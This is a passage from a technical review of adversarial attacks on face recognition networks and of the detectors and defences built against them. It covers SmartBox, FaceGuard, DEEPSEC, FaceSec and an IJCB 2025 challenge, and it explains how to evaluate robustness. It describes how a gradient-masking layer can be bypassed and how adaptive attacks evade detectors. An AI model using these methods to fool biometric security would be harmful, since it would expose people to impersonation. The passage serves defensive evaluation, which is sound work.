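The network receives $I+L(I)$. As the difference approaches zero, so does its cube root, and the input approaches the original image. But the gradient of the cube root grows without limit. For a difference of one millionth, the root is 0.01 and its gradient is about 3,333. At zero, the gradient is undefined, so attacks such as FGSM have no direction to follow.

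Goel and colleagues used SmartBox to generate the attacks, and their data included 3,224 face images from PaSC. They trained on 80% of each person's images and tested identification on the rest. FGSM reduced the accuracy of the network DenseNet to 0.0%, but with the extra layer it was 65.13%. The layer did not reduce accuracy on clean faces, where DenseNet scored 64.98% without it and 65.13% with it.

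FGSM returned the photographs unchanged, so the defended network's score was the same with and without the attack. The L2 attack and EAD returned black images, which a system can discard. These results show that the attack code failed, not that the network can recognise a face despite a perturbation.

An attacker could bypass the layer by removing it from a copy of the network. The layer has no trained weights and doesn't alter the image, so the copy produces the same outputs and has a normal gradient. Adversarial examples made on the copy would pass through the layer and fool the defended network just as well. The layer also doesn't stop a common black-box attack, in which the adversarial images are made on a substitute network. Goel and colleagues claim protection against black-box attackers and those with limited knowledge, but leave attackers who know both the network and the defence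 to future work.

On small pictures of objects, VGG-16 with the extra layer scored 51.4% under PGD, compared with 77.2% under FGSM. Goel and colleagues attribute the lower score to the layer letting through the random noise that PGD adds before its first gradient step.

They also describe a version that does filter the image, by combining 80% of the original with 10% each of two smoothed copies. Even if smoothing completely removed the perturbation from both copies, 80% of it would remain in the result. In the linear example used earlier to compare attacks, removing the other 20% would undo the DeepFool attack but not FGSM.

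Stronger changes to the photograph may help with face verification. Vakhshiteh and colleagues describe a 2019 defence by Kurnianggoro and Jo that converts a face image to greyscale, crops and rotates it, and combines the network's decisions. This reduced the effect of attacks on faces from the VGGFace2 collection without retraining the network. Unlike DNDNet's main layer, it can also weaken perturbations made on another network, because it changes the image before recognition. However, the network must run again for each additional version of the photograph, and cropping or removing colour can discard details that help to recognise a clean face. The colour conversion would have no effect on the Yale photographs, which are already greyscale.

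## Judging whether robustness results can be compared

Deb and colleagues ran the most detailed outside test of SmartBox's code, comparing it with their own defence, FaceGuard. For each of six attacks, they tested every detector on 9,164 clean photographs from LFW and 9,164 attacked ones. The detector they call SmartBox classified 56.77% of the images correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%.

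### What the SmartBox score measures

That score is for one detector, not for SmartBox as a whole. Deb and colleagues call the method adaptive noise and entropy detection, which matches the detector that filters an image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. The PCA-based detector from the same repository averaged 64.28%.

Half the images were clean, so an accuracy of 56.77% means the SmartBox detector flagged attacked images only 13.5 percentage points more often than clean ones. If it flagged 6.9% of clean faces, the rate Liang and colleagues found for ImageNet photographs, it caught about 20% of the attacks.

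Deb and colleagues also repeated the test with three training sets, one containing three gradient-based attacks, one containing the other three attacks, and one containing all six. The SmartBox detector's scores were identical to two decimal places each time, while the PCA-based detector's accuracy on one attack rose from 50.28% to 76.78% when the training set included that attack. The SmartBox detector's scores probably didn't change because it has no learned parameters, an explanation Deb and colleagues don't discuss. If so, training on more faces couldn't have helped it, and the test measures how well its fixed settings work on faces.

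Detectors developed for object recognition seem to work poorly on faces. Liang and colleagues caught 94.5% of DeepFool attacks on the object network GoogLeNet, but the SmartBox detector's accuracy against DeepFool on the face dataset LFW was 51.32%. The change in photographs may not be the only reason, because the target networks also differed and Deb and colleagues had adapted the attack to face verification.

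Deb and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. They also used a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, which could disadvantage a detector that scores on a different scale. The cut-off probably doesn't explain the SmartBox result, because a detector that only checks whether an answer changed doesn't use such a scale.

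### What an average hides

Three of the six attacks were designed for faces. AdvFaces uses a neural network to generate small changes around the eyes, nose and mouth. GFLM warps the shape of the face, and SemanticAdv edits facial attributes. The table shows how often ArcFace still accepted genuine pairs under each attack, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. It also shows how accurately three of the detectors classified the images. One detector, which Goswami and colleagues published in 2019, uses the responses of a face network's filters. All figures are percentages from Deb and colleagues.

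| Attack | Genuine pairs accepted | SmartBox detector | Goswami and colleagues (2019) | FaceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.23 | 58.79 | 84.56 | 99.85 |
| PGD | 4.91 | 62.53 | 91.32 | 99.85 |
| DeepFool | 36.18 | 51.32 | 89.75 | 99.85 |
| AdvFaces | 0.17 | 54.87 | 76.51 | 99.84 |
| GFLM | 68.03 | 50.97 | 52.97 | 99.61 |
| SemanticAdv | 70.05 | 62.14 | 81.12 | 99.85 |
| Average | 34.27 | 56.77 | 79.37 | 99.81 |

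The detector by Goswami and colleagues averages 79.37%, but on GFLM it does little better than guessing. An attacker can choose the attack, so the average is a poor measure of how safe the system is.

The attack with the lowest detection score isn't always the most dangerous, because an attacker must fool both the detector and the face network. If the detector flags 5% of clean images, its accuracy figures imply that it misses 89% of GFLM images and 42% of AdvFaces images. But GFLM makes ArcFace reject only 32% of genuine pairs, while AdvFaces makes it reject almost all of them. If evading the detector and fooling ArcFace are independent, about 28% of GFLM attempts succeed, compared with 42% of AdvFaces attempts.

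Averages can also be wrong. Deb and colleagues report a mean of 87.03% for a 2020 detector by Agarwal and others, but its six scores average 82.34%. The reported standard deviation fits the six scores, so the mean is probably the error. The detector's score on SemanticAdv is also 87.03%.

The choice of training attacks can matter more than the choice of detector. A simple neural network by Gong and colleagues averaged 97.54% accuracy after training on all six attacks. When it was trained only on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, its accuracy on GFLM fell from 99.92% to 50.00%.

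FaceGuard avoids this problem by creating its own attacks during training. A generator network $G$ takes a face $x$ and a list of random numbers $z$, and produces a perturbation that lowers the similarity score. To keep it from repeating one pattern, Deb and colleagues reward it for producing different perturbations from different random numbers:

$$\text{diversity}=\text{average of}\ \frac{\lVert G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\rVert_1}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert_1}$$

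The detector learns to recognise these images while the generator is still changing. A third network, the purifier, learns to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. The detector wrongly flagged 28 of the 9,164 clean faces and missed 46 of the 54,984 attacked ones, 44 of which came from GFLM. The purifier raised ArcFace's average genuine accept rate under attack from 34.27% to 77.46%. But the attacks in this test were designed to fool ArcFace, not the detector.

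### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers this way and evaded all of them. To evade a detector, they added a second penalty to their L2 attack. For the density measure in Feinman and colleagues' method, where $d(x')$ is the density of image $x'$, the attack becomes:

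$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,\big(g(x+\delta)+h(x+\delta)\big),\qquad h(x')=\max\big(-\log d(x')-\eta,\,0\big)$$

As before, $g$ is the penalty for failing to fool the network. The new penalty $h$ is zero once the image is typical enough to pass the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose $\eta$ so that the attacked image had to look more typical than half of the training images. The attack worked on handwritten digits, but the average perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. The density measure failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects, even without an adaptive attack.

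Several of the methods that SmartBox probably includes were among the ten:

| SmartBox method | Did Carlini and Wagner test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution filter statistics | Yes | Failed against the ordinary L2 attack |
| Artifacts learning | Yes, if it is Feinman and colleagues' method | Adaptive attacks evaded both of its measures |
| PCA-based detection | Depends on which version SmartBox uses | Adaptive attacks defeated the two earlier candidates; the 2018 detector came later |
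| Adaptive noise reduction | No | Its developers ran their own adaptive test |

One of the earlier PCA methods seemed to work on digits only because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always black and the attacks changed them. On the object pictures, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. Cropped faces have no such black border, so the method's success on digits is a poor guide to how it would perform on faces.

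Feinman and colleagues' other measure switches off random parts of the network. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Their next attack, designed to fool many randomly altered copies of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time on digits. Had they stopped after the first attack, the defence would have looked much stronger than it was. They still considered it the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, because attacks on the object pictures needed a perturbation about five times as large, though people still couldn't see it.

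Liang and colleagues tested adaptive noise reduction on 1,000 handwritten digits. It caught 98.9% of the images altered by an L2 attack that ignored the detector. When the attack also required the network to give the same answer before and after filtering, the attack succeeded 67.4% of the time. A stronger attack might do better, because Liang and colleagues describe checking this condition as the attack runs, but not calculating gradients through the filter. Carlini and Wagner calculated gradients through a simple averaging filter by treating it as an extra layer of the network, and their attack didn't need a larger perturbation.

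This limits what any toolbox can provide. SmartBox's four attacks, in their standard form, target only the recognition network. A researcher who adds a new detector can run these attacks immediately but must still write an adaptive attack for that detector.

### Errors in the benchmark itself

A common platform can also give many researchers the same wrong result. DEEPSEC (Ling et al., 2019) combined many attacks and defences in one system, as SmartBox did for faces. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) examined four of its attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

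His main objection was that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial images on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. This tests whether attacks transfer, but DEEPSEC's developers described it as a white-box test. They also judged each defence by its average score across different attacks, although an attacker would use the most effective attack.

DEEPSEC's attack code was also too weak. Its version of FGSM fooled a digit network 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version fooled the same network 66% of the time. Random variation made the results even harder to interpret. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

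Another mistake came from comparing success rates calculated over different sets of images. Against one defence, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for a one-step attack and 16.3% for its stronger, repeated version. But the 39% covered only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended network, while the 16.3% covered all 1,000. The one-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the repeated attack on 163, so the reported rates ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

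DEEPSEC's developers defended their approach in a GitHub discussion with Carlini (2019), arguing that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best possible one, and that users could run the attacks directly on most defended networks by replacing the model file. Carlini answered that security researchers have always considered adaptive attacks necessary for judging robustness. The developers are right that no test can rule out a better attack, so a good score should be treated cautiously, but that doesn't justify skipping the adaptive test. Replacing the model file would make the test white-box, but the attack still wouldn't try to evade a separate detector.

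### What later face benchmarks fix and vary

Later face recognition benchmarks state their assumptions about the attacker more clearly. In RobFR, Yang and colleagues vary the attacker's goal (avoiding recognition or impersonation), the norm that limits the perturbation, and whether the attack is white-box or black-box. They measure how well face networks recognise people under attack rather than the detection of attacked images.

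*FaceSec* also tests recognition. It adds wearable attacks, such as printed eyeglass frames, stickers and patterned face masks, and compares a perturbation made for one photograph with one that must work on a whole batch. For face verification, it sets the false accept rate at 0.1% and uses photographs of 100 people from LFW. With so few people, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between networks are weak evidence that one is more robust.

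Its results also show why a defence needs more than one test. The developers retrained five networks on faces with adversarial rectangles added, a method originally designed to resist eyeglass attacks. Face masks still fooled four of the five more than 70% of the time. Retraining reduced the mask attack's success on the fifth, FaceNet, from 100% to 24%, but helped much less against eyeglasses and stickers.

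A contest at the biometrics conference IJCB took the opposite approach by fixing the attacks and letting teams submit different defences. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes separate tracks for detection and for resilience, meaning correct recognition under attack. Teams trained on images from ten attacks, all made with an ArcFace model as the substitute network. The organisers then used a hidden test set with four attacks: black grid lines, changes to the most significant bits of pixel values, and two gradient methods, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM.

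The organisers describe the test attacks as unseen, but PI-FGSM was also in the training data, so only three were new. The grid lines and bit changes resemble the distortions that Goswami and colleagues used in 2018.

The best detector reached an AUC of 0.9995. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another detector, from Team-Roma, scored 0.9888 overall but only 0.7730 on grid lines. This weakness lowered its overall score only slightly because few of the attacked images had a grid. The test set included 44,000 attacks meant to avoid recognition, which used four methods including grid lines, and 220,000 impersonation attacks, none of which used grid lines. If the four methods were equally common, only about 4% of the attacked images had a grid. A detector with an AUC of 0.7730 on those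 and a perfect score on the rest would still reach 0.99.

The resilience track combined two measures. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that work:

$$\text{robustness}=(1-\text{EER})\times(1-\text{ASR})$$

Team-Roma won with a score of 0.5123, using a FaceNet model that blurs each photograph before recognition. It scored 0.8969 against impersonation with SI-FGSM, but only 0.1407 against changes to the most significant bits. The system with the best score on grid lines had an equal error rate of 39% on clean photographs, which would make it useless at a border gate. Robustness scores therefore need to be reported with the clean error rate.

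Tremoço and colleagues say that most earlier face benchmarks did not treat attack detection as a separate goal. They discuss RobFR and FaceSec but do not cite SmartBox, which had offered detectors for attacked faces seven years earlier. Their point about the lack of large public sets of attacked faces is stronger, since a toolbox alone doesn't ensure that two teams test on the same images.

### When attacks are rare

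The contest's error rates and F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, imply that about one in three test images was attacked. At a real checkpoint the share is probably far smaller. If $p$ is the share of attacked images, $m$ the share of attacks the detector misses and $f$ the share of clean images it flags, the share of alarms that are real attacks is:

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

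Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacked. The winning detector misses 0.19% of attacks, so it catches almost all 100. It also flags 3.47% of the 99,900 clean images, which is about 3,500 false alarms, so only one alarm in 36 is real. In the contest, where one image in three was attacked, about 94% of the same detector's alarms were real.

The last column of the table applies this calculation to every detector in Tremoço and colleagues, again with one attack per 1,000 images.

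| Detector | Attacks missed (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 (winner) | 0.19 | 3.47 | 2.8 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16 | 16.98 | 0.6 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73 | 0.43 | 17.5 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49 | 15.21 | 0.7 |
| SaeidUCC | 100 | 0 | No alarms |

If staff have to check every alarm by hand, Team-Roma's detector might be the better choice even though it misses more attacks. But with a different cut-off, the winner might also produce fewer false alarms. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting the share of attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of clean images. The contest ranked detectors separately on each measure and added up the ranks, so SaeidUCC's detector ranked first on false alarms by flagging nothing.

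### When two results are comparable

Two robustness scores support a direct comparison only if the tests share:

- the clean photographs, and whether the people in them also appeared in the training data;
- the face network under attack and its verification threshold;
- the attack code, the size of the perturbations and the rule for which images count;
- the attacks that the defender could use for training;
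- the attacker's knowledge of the defence;
- the measure, including the false alarm rate and, where it affects the score, the share of attacked images.

The detectors in Deb and colleagues' comparison meet most of these conditions. The main difference is that FaceGuard's competitors could train on the six test attacks. That should have favoured them, so FaceGuard's lead is hard to dismiss. But nobody can tell from the published scores whether FaceGuard, with an accuracy of 99.81%, is better than the contest winner, with an AUC of 0.9995, because the photographs, attacks and measures all differ. To find out, someone would have to run both detectors on the same attacked faces at the same false alarm rate, and then write an adaptive attack for each.
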